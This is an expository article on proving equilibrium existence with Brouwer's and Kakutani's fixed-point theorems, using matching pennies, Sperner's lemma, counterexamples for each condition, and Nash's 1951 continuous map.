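# Proving That Equilibria Exist with the Brouwer and Kakutani Fixed-Point Theorems

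## What an equilibrium existence proof has to show

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people or organisations make choices and each one's result depends on what the others choose. An equilibrium of such a situation is a combination of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. For systems that change step by step, such as a population counted once a year, an equilibrium is a state that the system does not leave once it is in it. An existence proof shows that there is at least one equilibrium, but it need not find one or indicate where to look. Such proofs often use fixed points, the points that a map (a rule that assigns to each point of a set some point) leaves where they are. The two main theorems are L. E. J. Brouwer's, for maps that send a point to a single point, and Shizuo Kakutani's, for rules that send a point to a set of points.

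### Games and best responses

In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), John Nash defined a finite game as one with n players, each of whom has a finite set of options, which he called pure strategies. A strategy profile is a combination of pure strategies, one for each player. Each player also has a payoff function, which assigns a real number to every strategy profile. This number measures how much the player likes the outcome.

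In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's coin. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to the second if they differ. Each cell below lists the first player's payoff first.

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **First player: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

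Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, presents the same conflict as a penalty shot with the roles swapped. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker picks, and the kicker wants the opposite.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because one player can always gain by switching sides of the coin. The second player gains by switching when the coins match, and the first player does when they differ.

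Players can also choose at random by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. A pure strategy is the special case that gives one option probability 1. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, recounts that von Neumann, who laid the foundations of the theory in the 1920s, pictured a player who sets the probabilities, draws a number from an urn and plays the strategy with that number. Each player's payoff then becomes an expected payoff, the average of that player's payoffs in the table, weighted by the probability that the players' independent draws select each cell.

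Let the first player choose heads with probability p and the second with probability q. The coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) and differ with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The first player's expected payoff is the difference between the two, which simplifies to

(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

and the second player's is the same number with its sign reversed. The best responses follow at once. If q is above 1/2, the second factor is positive and the first player does best with p = 1. If q is below 1/2, the best choice is p = 0. At q = 1/2 the payoff is 0 whatever p is, so every p is a best response. The second player's rule runs the other way: q = 0 when p is above 1/2, q = 1 when p is below 1/2, and anything at all when p = 1/2. Hence the profile in which both players choose heads with probability one half is a Nash equilibrium.

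The equilibrium p = q = 1/2 is also the only one. If p were above 1/2 in some equilibrium, q would have to be 0, but the best response to q = 0 is p = 0, a contradiction. A value of p below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. If p is exactly 1/2, q must also be 1/2, because the first player's best response to any other q is p = 0 or p = 1.

Although a player has infinitely many mixed strategies to switch to, only the pure ones need checking, as lecture slides from Washington State University (2017) and Farina's notes both explain. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If no pure strategy improves a player's payoff, no mixture does either. Nash also concluded that in equilibrium, every pure strategy a player uses with positive probability must itself be a best response. In matching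 pennies, for example, the first player has no positive reason to pick p = 1/2, since every p gives the same expected payoff against q = 1/2. But p must be 1/2 in equilibrium because the second player would exploit any other value.

A game may have several equilibria, and they need not be equally good. In Farina's example, two people each either insist on their own choice of outing or accept the other's. If one insists and the other accepts, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both insist or both accept, each gets 0. It is an equilibrium for either person to insist while the other accepts. In a third equilibrium, each insists with probability 5/6 and expects a payoff of only 5/6, which is less than the worse payoff in the other two. A proof that some equilibrium exists does not single out any of the three.

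### Resting states and fixed points

An iterated system has a state x(t) at each step t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and an update map f that gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t)). The state may be a single number or a long list of them. A resting state is a fixed point of f, meaning a state x with f(x) = x. Narahari (2012), in *Existence of Nash Equilibrium*, illustrates fixed points with f(x) = x² on the numbers from 0 to 1, which has two, 0 and 1. A system that starts at exactly 1 stays there, but one that starts at 0.99 approaches 0.

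A resting state of an update map is a fixed point by definition. A game has no built-in update map, so we have to define one before we can describe a Nash equilibrium as a fixed point. The natural choice sends each strategy profile to the profiles made up of best responses to it. In a note published in 1950, Nash (1949) wrote that one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is then a profile that counters itself. In matching pennies, only heads–tails counters heads–heads, and the four pure profiles form a cycle in which each is countered only by the next, so none of them counters itself. The profile in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability is an equilibrium, because every profile counters it, including itself.

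Farina points out that turning this into a theorem is difficult because a player may have many best responses and the response has to vary continuously. Both difficulties appear in matching pennies at q = 1/2, where the first player's best response jumps from p = 0 to p = 1 and every value in between is equally good. Nash's note used Kakutani's theorem, which covers maps whose values are sets, and the 1951 paper instead used a continuous map with the same fixed points.

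### The procedure, carried out once

An existence proof of this type has four parts.

1. Choose the set of candidates, for example all mixed-strategy profiles of a game or all possible states of a system.
2. Choose a map that sends every point of this set to a point (or a set of points) in the same set.
3. Prove that every fixed point of the map is an equilibrium.
4. Check that the set and the map satisfy the conditions of a fixed-point theorem.

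The theorem then supplies a fixed point, which by the third part is an equilibrium. Without the third part, the fixed point might not be an equilibrium. For example, the map that leaves every mixed-strategy profile of matching pennies unchanged satisfies all the conditions of Brouwer's theorem, and heads–heads is one of its fixed points but not an equilibrium. Nash's 1951 proof also shows the converse, that every equilibrium is a fixed point, but existence does not depend on it. For an iterated system, the third part is immediate because an equilibrium is by definition a fixed point of the update map. The harder part is the second, showing that the map never takes a state out of the chosen set.

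The procedure is short in one dimension. Suppose a town has a bridge and a tunnel, and let x be the share of drivers who take the bridge today. Tomorrow's share depends on how crowded the bridge is today and equals f(x), where f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The candidates are the shares in [0,1], the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. Tomorrow's share is also between 0 and 1, so f maps [0,1] to itself. A fixed point of f is a share that stays the same from day to day, which is a resting state.

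Let g(x) = f(x) − x, the change from one day to the next. Then g(0) = f(0) is at least 0, because no share is negative, and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0, because no share exceeds 1. If g is zero at either end, that end is a fixed point. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and it is continuous because it is the difference of two continuous functions. The intermediate value theorem says that a continuous function on an interval takes every value between its values at the two ends, so there is a point x* with g(x*) = 0, which means f(x*) = x*. Geometrically, the graph of f runs unbroken from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal y = x.

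For example, let f(x) = 1 − x². Then g(0) = 1 and g(1) = −1, so an equilibrium exists. Solving x² + x = 1 places it at about 0.618, but the proof doesn't require solving for it. The proof also doesn't show that traffic settles there. A town that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.64, then to about 0.59, 0.65 and 0.58, and the swings widen until nearly everyone takes the bridge one day and the tunnel the next.

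### Sets, shapes and correspondences

The general theorems put conditions on the shape of the set and on the map, because in two or more dimensions there are no left and right ends at which to compare signs. Stating these conditions requires a few exact terms.

A set in finite-dimensional space is compact if it is bounded and contains all its boundary points. The interval [0,1] is compact. Without its endpoints, it is bounded but does not contain its boundary points 0 and 1, so it is not compact. The half-line of all numbers from 0 upwards contains its only boundary point, 0, but it is unbounded, so it is not compact either.

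A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but the circle around its edge is not, because a segment between two points on the circle passes through the inside. A set of two or more separate points is not convex either, which is the geometric reason for using mixed strategies. The four pure profiles of matching pennies are the corners of a square, and letting the probabilities p and q take every value from 0 to 1 fills in the square.

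A set that is not convex does not rule out an equilibrium. Narahari stresses that the conditions in these theorems are sufficient and not necessary, and the prisoner's dilemma is an easy illustration. Two suspects may each deny or confess. With Farina's numbers, each gets −1 if both deny and −2 if both confess, while a lone confessor gets 0 and the other suspect −3. Confessing is the better choice whatever the other suspect does, so confess–confess is an equilibrium in pure strategies, even though the set of pure profiles is again just four separate points. (It is also worse for both suspects than deny–deny. Being an equilibrium is no certificate of quality.)

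A simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of options. For two options it is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle. Wilkins (2024), in *Game Theory and Nash Equilibria*, uses the triangle for rock, paper, scissors. Each corner is a pure strategy, and the centre is the strategy that plays all three with probability 1/3. Every simplex is convex, because a weighted average of two distributions is also a distribution. It is compact because its coordinates all lie between 0 and 1 and a limit of distributions is still a distribution. The mixed-strategy profiles of a finite game form a product of simplices, one for each player, which is also compact and convex. In matching pennies, each player's simplex is a segment, and the product is a filled square.

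A correspondence assigns to each point a set of points instead of a single point. For example, the first player's best response in matching pennies is {0} when q is below 1/2, the whole interval [0,1] when q = 1/2, and {1} when q is above 1/2. A fixed point of a correspondence is a point that belongs to its own image set.

The graph of a correspondence is the set of all pairs (x, y) with y in the image of x. The graph is closed if y is in the image of x whenever x_n tends to x, y_n tends to y, and each y_n is in the image of x_n. The first player's best responses have a closed graph, which runs along the bottom of the square to q = 1/2, straight up, and then along the top. As q approaches 1/2 from the right, the best response is always 1, and 1 belongs to the image of 1/2. If the first player always broke the tie at q = 1/2 by choosing heads, the image of 1/2 would be only {1}. The best response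 would still be 0 as q approached 1/2 from the left, but 0 would no longer belong to the image of 1/2, so the graph would not be closed. Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, called the closed-graph property upper semi-continuity. Most later writers use the term upper hemicontinuity, which Narahari defines as a closed graph plus a boundedness condition that holds automatically when all the images lie in one compact set.

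### History

L. E. J. Brouwer proved the fixed-point theorem in *Über Abbildung von Mannigfaltigkeiten*, published in 1911 in a journal volume dated 1912. It was a result in topology, the study of properties that survive continuous deformation. In 1928 von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, by which both players have optimal mixed strategies in any finite two-person game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Wilkins writes that this proof used Brouwer's theorem. Kjeldsen went through the proof step by step and found no mention of fixed points, although a modern reader can extract a fixed-point argument from its last stage. On this evidence, Kjeldsen's account is the safer one. Von Neumann made the connection explicit in a 1937 paper on an economy that grows while its proportions stay the same. The paper proved a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem and remarked that it also solved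 the old problem about games "in a new way". Kakutani's three-page paper of 1941 gave the generalisation its current form, with a simpler proof, and derived both of von Neumann's results from it. In 1950 Nash, at David Gale's suggestion, used Kakutani's theorem to extend the existence result to any finite number of players, without requiring that gains and losses cancel. A year later Nash published a second proof, which uses Brouwer's theorem directly.

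## Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems and what each condition does

Brouwer's theorem concerns continuous maps, those for which f(x_n) tends to f(x) whenever x_n tends to x. In the form that game theorists use, it runs:

> Let X be a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space, and let f be a continuous map from X to itself. Then f(x) = x for some x in X.

Kakutani's theorem puts a correspondence in place of the map:

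> Let X be a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space, and let F be a correspondence that assigns to every point of X a non-empty, convex subset of X. If F has a closed graph, then some x in X belongs to F(x).

A common illustration of Brouwer's theorem uses two identical sheets of paper. If you crumple one and drop it on the other so that nothing hangs over the edge, some point of the crumpled sheet lies exactly above the matching point of the flat one.

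Kakutani (1941) first stated the theorem for a simplex and extended it to every closed, bounded, convex set in a corollary. He did not state that each set F(x) must contain at least one point, although his proof requires it. Glicksberg (1952), who extended the theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, stated this condition.

Brouwer's theorem is the special case of Kakutani's in which every F(x) consists of a single point f(x). The graph is then closed exactly when f is continuous. To see that a closed graph implies continuity, suppose that x_n tends to x but f(x_n) does not tend to f(x). Because X is compact, some subsequence of f(x_n) tends to a point y other than f(x). The graph of f does not contain (x, y), so it is not closed.

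### Sperner's lemma

In one dimension, the graph of f has to cross the diagonal of a square. Nachbar (2022) points out in *Fixed Point Theorems* that this argument already fails when X is two-dimensional. The graph and the diagonal are then both two-dimensional surfaces in a four-dimensional cube. A surface cannot cut the cube in two, just as a line cannot cut a room in two, so there is no obvious reason why the graph can't wind around the diagonal without touching it.

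In 1929, Bronisław Knaster, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Stefan Mazurkiewicz published a more elementary proof of Brouwer's theorem, using a lemma about coloured grids that Emanuel Sperner had published a year earlier. The proof is easiest to follow for a triangle.

Each point of the triangle has three coordinates (x₁, x₂, x₃) that are at least 0 and sum to 1, like the probabilities of three options. Corner 1 is (1, 0, 0), corner 2 is (0, 1, 0) and corner 3 is (0, 0, 1). On the side between corners 1 and 2, the third coordinate is 0. The points whose coordinates are all multiples of 1/t form a grid that cuts the triangle into t² small triangles.

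Let f be a continuous map from the triangle to itself, and write f₁(x), f₂(x) and f₃(x) for the coordinates of f(x). Give each grid point x a colour i for which

xᵢ > 0 and fᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ.

A point x can take colour i if x has some weight on corner i and f does not increase that weight. At least one colour always qualifies. If f increased every coordinate that is positive at x, those coordinates would sum to more than 1 at f(x), since they sum to exactly 1 at x. That is impossible because f(x) is also in the triangle. If several colours qualify, any of them works.

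The rule restricts the colours on the border. Corner i has only one positive coordinate, so it gets colour i. A point on the side between corners 1 and 2 gets colour 1 or 2, and the other sides work the same way.

For example, let f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₃, x₁, x₂). This map rotates the triangle by a third of a turn, and its only fixed point is the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With t = 2 there are six grid points and four small triangles. Where two colours qualify, the table lists the lower-numbered one.

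| Grid point x | f(x) | Colours that qualify | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 1, 2 | 1 |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1, 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 2, 3 | 2 |

The small triangle at corner 3 is the only one with all three colours. By Sperner's lemma, the number of such triangles is odd whenever the border follows the restrictions above, so there is always at least one.

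The proof is a counting argument. *Fixed Point Theorems* (Oyama, 2024) pictures it as a house whose rooms are the small triangles. A door is a short edge with colour 1 at one end and colour 2 at the other. Along the side of the big triangle from corner 1 to corner 2, the colour starts at 1 and ends at 2, so it changes an odd number of times, and this side has an odd number of doors. The other two sides have no doors, because one lacks colour 1 and the other lacks colour 2.

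A room with all three colours has exactly one door. A room with only the colours 1 and 2 has two doors, because one of the colours occurs twice. All other rooms have none. If we add up the doors of all the rooms, we count each inner door twice, since it belongs to two rooms, and each border door once. The number of border doors is odd, so the total is odd. The rooms with two doors contribute an even number, so the number of rooms with one door must be odd.

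In *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, Jiang and Leyton-Brown reach the same result by walking through the doors. In the example, the only door from outside is between (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The room behind it has one other door, which leads to the middle room, and the middle room's other door leads to the room at corner 3, where the walk ends. No walk can visit a room twice, because each room has at most two doors. A walk from the border therefore either leaves through another border door or stops in a room with all three colours. The border has an odd number of doors, so at least one walk must stop inside. Methods for computing approximate fixed points also use such walks. Brouwer's original proof does not help compute them, according to *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017).

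The same counting argument works in higher dimensions, with small simplices as rooms. The number of doors on the border is odd because of the lemma for one dimension lower.

### From coloured triangles to a fixed point

A small triangle with all three colours need not contain a fixed point. The one in the table does not, because x₃ is at least 1/2 everywhere in it and 1/3 at the fixed point, which is the centre. But each corner of such a triangle gives an inequality, and the three inequalities become equalities in the limit as the grid gets finer.

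For each t, choose a small triangle with all three colours, and let p_t, q_t and r_t be its corners with colours 1, 2 and 3. The big triangle is compact, so some subsequence of the points p_t converges to a point z in it. The small triangles shrink, so q_t and r_t converge to the same z along that subsequence. The colours mean that

f₁(p_t) ≤ the first coordinate of p_t,
f₂(q_t) ≤ the second coordinate of q_t,
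f₃(r_t) ≤ the third coordinate of r_t.

Since f is continuous, both sides of each inequality converge, and in the limit fᵢ(z) ≤ zᵢ for i = 1, 2 and 3. The coordinates of f(z) and of z both sum to 1. If any of the three inequalities were strict, the coordinates of f(z) would have a smaller sum than those of z. So all three are equalities, and f(z) = z.

In the example with the rotated triangle, the grid with t = 10 has one small triangle with all three colours. Its corners are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). At t = 100 the corners are (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) and (0.33, 0.32, 0.35). Neither triangle contains the centre, but the triangles converge to it as t grows.

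The proof uses the self-map property twice, once to show that every grid point has a colour and once in the final comparison of sums. Both steps require f(x) to lie in the triangle. Compactness ensures that the limit exists and lies in the triangle, and continuity carries the inequalities over to it.

Minagawa (2025), in *On the (in)equivalence of Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Sperner's lemma*, uses an example to isolate the role of the limit. Suppose that only rational numbers exist, and let f(x) be 2 for x between 1 and √2 and 1 for x between √2 and 2. Then f is defined and continuous at every rational number from 1 to 2, because its only jump is at √2, which is not rational. Sperner's lemma still holds, so every grid has two neighbouring points with different colours, one on each side of √2. As the grids get finer, these pairs close in on √2, which is not in the domain, and f has no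 fixed point.

Although the number of three-coloured triangles is always odd, the number of fixed points need not be. The identity map on [0,1] has infinitely many. Nachbar also gives the map f(x) = −6x³ + 9x² − 3x + 4/9, which has two, because its graph crosses the diagonal at x = 1/6 and touches it without crossing at x = 2/3.

The proof so far covers simplices. To extend it to any compact, convex set X, Oyama places X inside a large simplex S and lets g(x) be the point of X nearest to x. Convexity ensures that there is only one nearest point, because if two points of X were equally near to x, their midpoint would also be in X and would be nearer still. Convexity also makes g continuous. Then f(g(x)) is a continuous map from S to S, so it has a fixed point z. All the map's values lie in X, so z does too. Since g maps each point of X to itself, z = f(g(z)) = f(z).

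Games need this step because a product of simplices, such as the square of mixed-strategy profiles in matching pennies, is generally not a simplex. Jiang and Leyton-Brown handle such products by placing a scaled-down copy inside a simplex of the same dimension and stretching it outwards along rays from an inner point until it fills the simplex. The stretching and its inverse are continuous, so each continuous map from the product to itself corresponds to one on the simplex, and a fixed point of either map gives a fixed point of the other.

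### Kakutani's proof

Kakutani's 1941 proof turns the correspondence into a sequence of ordinary maps and applies Brouwer's theorem to each. Let X again be a triangle, and let F satisfy the conditions of the theorem. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, cut X into small triangles that shrink as n grows. (Kakutani repeatedly cut each triangle into six by joining its centre to its corners and to the midpoints of its sides.) At every corner v of a small triangle, pick any point from F(v).

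Let f_n be the map from X to X that sends each corner to the point picked there. Within each small triangle, f_n sends a weighted average of the three corners to the same weighted average of the three picked points. The definitions on neighbouring triangles agree along their common side, so f_n is continuous. By Brouwer's theorem, it has a fixed point x_n.

Let a_n, b_n and c_n be the corners of the small triangle that contains x_n, let A_n, B_n and C_n be the points picked there, and let α_n, β_n and γ_n be the weights. Then

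x_n = α_n a_n + β_n b_n + γ_n c_n,
x_n = α_n A_n + β_n B_n + γ_n C_n.

The first line holds because x_n lies in its triangle, and the second because x_n is a fixed point of f_n. All these points and weights lie in compact sets, so they all converge along some subsequence. Let z be the limit of x_n. The corners a_n, b_n and c_n also tend to z, because the triangles shrink. Let A, B and C be the limits of the picked points, and α, β and γ the limits of the weights.

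Since a_n tends to z, A_n belongs to F(a_n) and A_n tends to A, the closed graph puts A in F(z). Likewise B and C belong to F(z). The second equation becomes

z = αA + βB + γC,

which makes z a weighted average of points of F(z). Because F(z) is convex, it contains all such averages, so z belongs to F(z).

Only that last step uses the convexity of the values. If the values are not convex, z is still an average of points of F(z), but it may not belong to F(z).

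A one-dimensional example shows why Kakutani's theorem requires convex values. Let F(x) be {1} for x below 1/2, {0} for x above 1/2, and the interval [0,1] at x = 1/2. The second player's best response in matching pennies depends on p in this way. Divide [0,1] into an odd number of equal parts, so that 1/2 is the midpoint of one of them. The map f_n equals 1 to the left of that part and 0 to the right, and falls linearly in between. Its fixed point is 1/2, which is the equal average of 1 and 0, the values picked from F at the ends of that part. In the limit, 1/2 is the average of two points of F(1/2), and F(1/2) contains this average because it is an interval. If F(1/2) contained only 0 and 1, the argument would fail only at this last step, because the average would not be in F(1/2).

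Shmalo (2018), in *Combinatorial Proof of Kakutani's Fixed Point Theorem*, explains why the proof can't just skip the maps f_n and colour the grid directly, using a picked value at each point. A three-coloured triangle would then give too little information. For a single-valued map, the three inequalities all end up restricting the same point f(z). For a correspondence, each restricts only one coordinate of one of three points A, B and C of F(z). Suppose z is the centre of the triangle and A, B and C are (0.3, 0.7, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first coordinate of A, the second of B and the third of C are all below 1/3, as the colours require, but all three points lie on one side of the triangle, so no average of them is the centre. Shmalo instead proves Kakutani's theorem with a stronger lemma that also restricts the colours in the interior, without using Brouwer's theorem.

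Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's and also implies it, so neither is logically stronger. Gourdel, Le Van and colleagues (2026), in *Hartman–Stampacchia theorems, Gale–Nikaidô–Debreu lemma, and Brouwer and Kakutani fixed-point theorems*, place the two in a longer cycle of results that imply one another. One of these, the Gale–Nikaidô–Debreu lemma, gives conditions under which a market has prices at which demand exceeds supply for no good. Another is the Hartman–Stampacchia theorem. If a continuous map h assigns an arrow to each point of a compact, convex set X, this theorem guarantees a point u in X such that no point of X lies further than u in the direction of h(u). To derive Brouwer's theorem for a continuous map f from X to itself, let h(x) = f(x) − x, the arrow from x to f(x). If f(u) differed from u, it would be a point of X further than u in the direction of h(u), which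 is impossible, so f(u) = u.

### Dropping one condition at a time

Each row of the table breaks one condition and keeps all the others. None of the maps or correspondences has a fixed point.

| Condition dropped | Set | Map or correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| X is closed | [0, 1), without the endpoint 1 | f(x) = (x + 1)/2 |
| X is bounded | all numbers from 0 upwards | f(x) = x + 1 |
| X is convex | a circle, without its inside | a quarter turn |
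| f is continuous | [0, 1] | f(x) = 1 for x up to 1/2, then 0 |
| f is a self-map | [0, 1] | f(x) = x + 1 |
| The values of F are non-empty | [0, 1] | {1} for x up to 1/3, the empty set between 1/3 and 2/3, {0} from 2/3 on |
| The values of F are convex | [0, 1] | {1} below 1/2, {0, 1} at 1/2, {0} above |
| The graph of F is closed | [0, 1] | {1} for x up to 1/2, {0} above |

In the first row, the equation x = (x + 1)/2 has the single solution x = 1, which the set lacks. Applying the map repeatedly from 0 gives 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which approach 1 but never reach it. Adding the endpoint 1 to the set restores the fixed point. Adding an endpoint does not work for x + 1 on the half-line, because repeated application gives points that grow without approaching any number.

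Both failures are examples of a general result that Victor Klee published in 1955, which Cheng, Liu and Zhang (2026) cite in *An Extension and Refinement of the Brouwer-Schauder-Tychonoff Fixed Point Theorem*. If every continuous map from a convex set to itself has a fixed point, then the set must be compact. For convex sets, therefore, any condition weaker than compactness would allow some continuous map with no fixed point, like those in the first two rows.

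The quarter turn leaves only the centre of the circle in place, and the centre is not on the circle. Nachbar uses a similar example to show that X being connected is not enough. A disc with a hole in the middle is compact and connected, but a half turn moves every point in it. Filling the hole makes the centre a fixed point.

Convexity has no converse as simple as the one for compactness, since some non-convex sets also have a fixed point for every continuous self-map. Nachbar's examples are a crescent and a five-pointed star. They have this property because a continuous deformation with a continuous inverse preserves it. If h deforms a pentagon into a star and f is a continuous self-map of the star, then applying h, then f, then the inverse of h gives a continuous self-map of the pentagon. This map has a fixed point x by Brouwer's theorem, so h(x) is a fixed point of f. The plus sign also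 has the property, although it cannot be deformed into a convex set in this way.

It does not follow that every compact set without holes will do. Call a set star-shaped if it contains a point p from which the straight segment to every other point stays inside the set. R. H. Bing described a continuous self-map of a compact star-shaped set, a cone constructed by R. J. Knill, that has no fixed point. Cheng and colleagues work out what survives. Their convexity index α measures how far one must shrink the smallest closed convex set around X towards p before it fits inside X. It is 1 exactly when a closed, bounded star-shaped set is convex. If α is above 0, every continuous self-map f has a point x with

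f(x) − p = (x − p)/α.

When α is 1, this is a fixed point. When α is smaller, f may instead move x directly away from p, multiplying its distance from p by up to 1/α.

The last two rows of the table and the correspondence from matching pennies differ only at x = 1/2. If F(1/2) is {1}, the graph is not closed, for the same reason as when the first player always breaks ties in favour of heads. This is the discontinuous map in the fourth row, written as a correspondence. If F(1/2) is {0, 1}, the graph is closed, but F(1/2) is not convex. If F(1/2) is all of [0, 1], both conditions hold and 1/2 is a fixed point.

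### Fixed points that the theorems do not cover

A set or map that breaks a condition may still have a fixed point. The map x/2 fixes 0 on the interval [0, 1), which is not closed, and on the half-line [0, ∞), which is not bounded. Reflecting a circle in a line through its centre fixes two points, although the circle is not convex. Nachbar gives a more extreme example, in which the set is all numbers between 0 and 1/3 or above 2/3, and the map sends 1/4 to itself and everything else to 0. The set is not closed, bounded or convex, and the map is neither continuous nor a self-map, since 0 lies outside the set, but 1/4 is still a fixed point.

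The conditions on X are strong because they have to guarantee a fixed point for every continuous self-map. An existence proof usually concerns only one map, or one family of maps, and some other feature of the map or family may be enough. For example, an increasing self-map of [0, 1] has a fixed point even if it jumps, as Nachbar observes when introducing a theorem of Alfred Tarski's. An upward jump can't carry the graph from above the diagonal to below it. The map in the table's fourth row avoids a fixed point by jumping down from 1 to 0. Shmalo proves a related result in higher dimensions for maps that may jump but, roughly speaking, do not push neighbouring points in opposing directions.

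When a condition fails, one has to find another theorem, change the set or the map, or show directly that the map has no fixed point.

### Which theorem to use

The choice of theorem depends on whether each state leads to one response or to several equally good ones. An update map gives a single next state, so Brouwer's theorem is the natural tool if the map is continuous, as it was for the share of drivers on the bridge. In a game, a player may have many best responses to the same profile, and Kakutani's theorem applies to the whole set of them. The proof must then show that this set is never empty, that mixtures of best responses are also best responses, and that the graph of the best-response correspondence is closed.

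Picking one best response from each set to use Brouwer's theorem usually produces a discontinuous function, as happens in matching pennies with a fixed tie-breaking rule. In 1951, Nash instead built a different continuous map whose fixed points are the equilibria. As Nachbar notes, for finite games Nash's proof takes some effort and an auxiliary construction, whereas the proof with Kakutani's theorem is almost immediate.

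We can also turn a map that jumps into a correspondence by filling in the gap at each jump. Kakutani's theorem then applies, but a fixed point of the correspondence may not be a fixed point of the original map. Suppose everyone in the town takes the bridge tomorrow if at most half took it today, and everyone takes the tunnel otherwise. Filling in the gap at 1/2 makes 1/2 a fixed point, but the town itself moves from 1/2 to 1 the next day, so 1/2 is not a resting state. In matching pennies the same filled-in interval is harmless, because a player who faces a coin with equal odds is indifferent among all the mixtures in it. Kakutani's theorem does not establish whether the filled-in points are genuine responses, so we have to check that in the problem itself.

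## Finite games with Brouwer's theorem

Nash's 1951 proof uses only Brouwer's theorem to show that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Most of the work is in finding a continuous map on the mixed-strategy profiles whose fixed points are the equilibria.

### Why the best response will not do

The obvious map sends each profile to the players' best responses, and the lectures in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) also start from this idea. It works in some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where confessing is each player's best response to anything the other does, so the map sends every profile to confess–confess. This constant map is continuous, and its only fixed point is the equilibrium.

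It fails when there are ties. As Jiang and Leyton-Brown point out, a player with two equally good pure strategies has infinitely many best responses, because any mixture of the two is just as good. In matching pennies, the map jumps where the opponent plays heads with probability 1/2, whichever best response we pick there. If both players break ties by playing heads with probability 1/2, the equilibrium is a fixed point, but Brouwer's theorem still does not apply because the map is discontinuous, and we had to know the equilibrium to choose this tie-breaking rule.

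The remedy is to use better responses instead of best responses. The map moves each player only part of the way towards a better strategy, and the move shrinks to zero as the advantage of that strategy does.

### Nash's map

Take one player and hold the others' strategies fixed. Let x(a) be the probability that the player now gives to the pure strategy a. Let U be the player's current expected payoff, and U(a) the expected payoff from switching to a. The gain of a is

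g(a) = max(0, U(a) − U),

the improvement that a offers, or 0 if it offers none. Let G be the sum of the player's gains. The map replaces x(a) with

x′(a) = (x(a) + g(a)) / (1 + G).

It changes all players' strategies at once and uses the old profile to work out every gain.

In matching pennies, suppose both players choose heads with probability 0.75. The first player's expected payoff is (2 × 0.75 − 1)(2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.25, and the second player's is −0.25.

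| Strategy | Probability | Payoff from switching to it | Gain | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/1.25 = 0.8 |
| First player: tails | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 |
| Second player: heads | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.75/1.75 = 3/7 |
| Second player: tails | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1/1.75 = 4/7 |

The heads-probabilities (0.75, 0.75) therefore become (0.8, 3/7). The first player, who wants the coins to match, moves towards heads, and the second player moves towards tails. At (0.5, 0.5), every pure strategy has an expected payoff of 0, the same as each player's current payoff, so all gains are zero and the map leaves the profile unchanged.

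The map is a device for the proof, not a theory of how people adjust. If the players bet 10 coins instead of one, every gain is ten times as large and the map sends (0.75, 0.75) to about (0.93, 0.09), but the equilibrium stays the same. The proof does not show whether applying the map repeatedly leads to an equilibrium.

### Checking the conditions

The set of mixed-strategy profiles is a product of simplices, which is compact and convex, so Brouwer's theorem covers it. There are several ways to extend the theorem from a simplex to such a product. Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, place the product inside one large simplex that has a coordinate for each pure strategy of each player. In matching pennies, the profile (p, q) becomes the point (p/2, (1 − p)/2, q/2, (1 − q)/2). To go back, they divide each player's block of coordinates by its sum. This fails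 at points such as (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), where the second player's block sums to zero, so they move the point towards the uniform distribution before dividing. Their proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Only 584 of its 4,768 lines deal with games, and most of the rest establish Brouwer's theorem for products.

The map must also send profiles to profiles. The new probabilities are not negative, because x(a) and g(a) are not. They sum to 1, because the numerators x(a) + g(a) sum to the denominator, 1 + G. Without the maximum, the first player's gains in the example would be 0.25 for heads and −0.75 for tails, and the formula would give heads a probability of 2 and tails a probability of −1. If we left out the division, the probabilities would be 1 and 0.25, which sum to 1.25.

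Finally, the map is continuous. Expected payoffs are sums of payoffs weighted by products of probabilities, so they are continuous in those probabilities. Subtracting, taking the maximum with 0 and adding all preserve continuity, and so does dividing by a number that is never below 1. The maximum puts a kink in the graph where a gain reaches zero, but Brouwer's theorem doesn't require the map to be differentiable.

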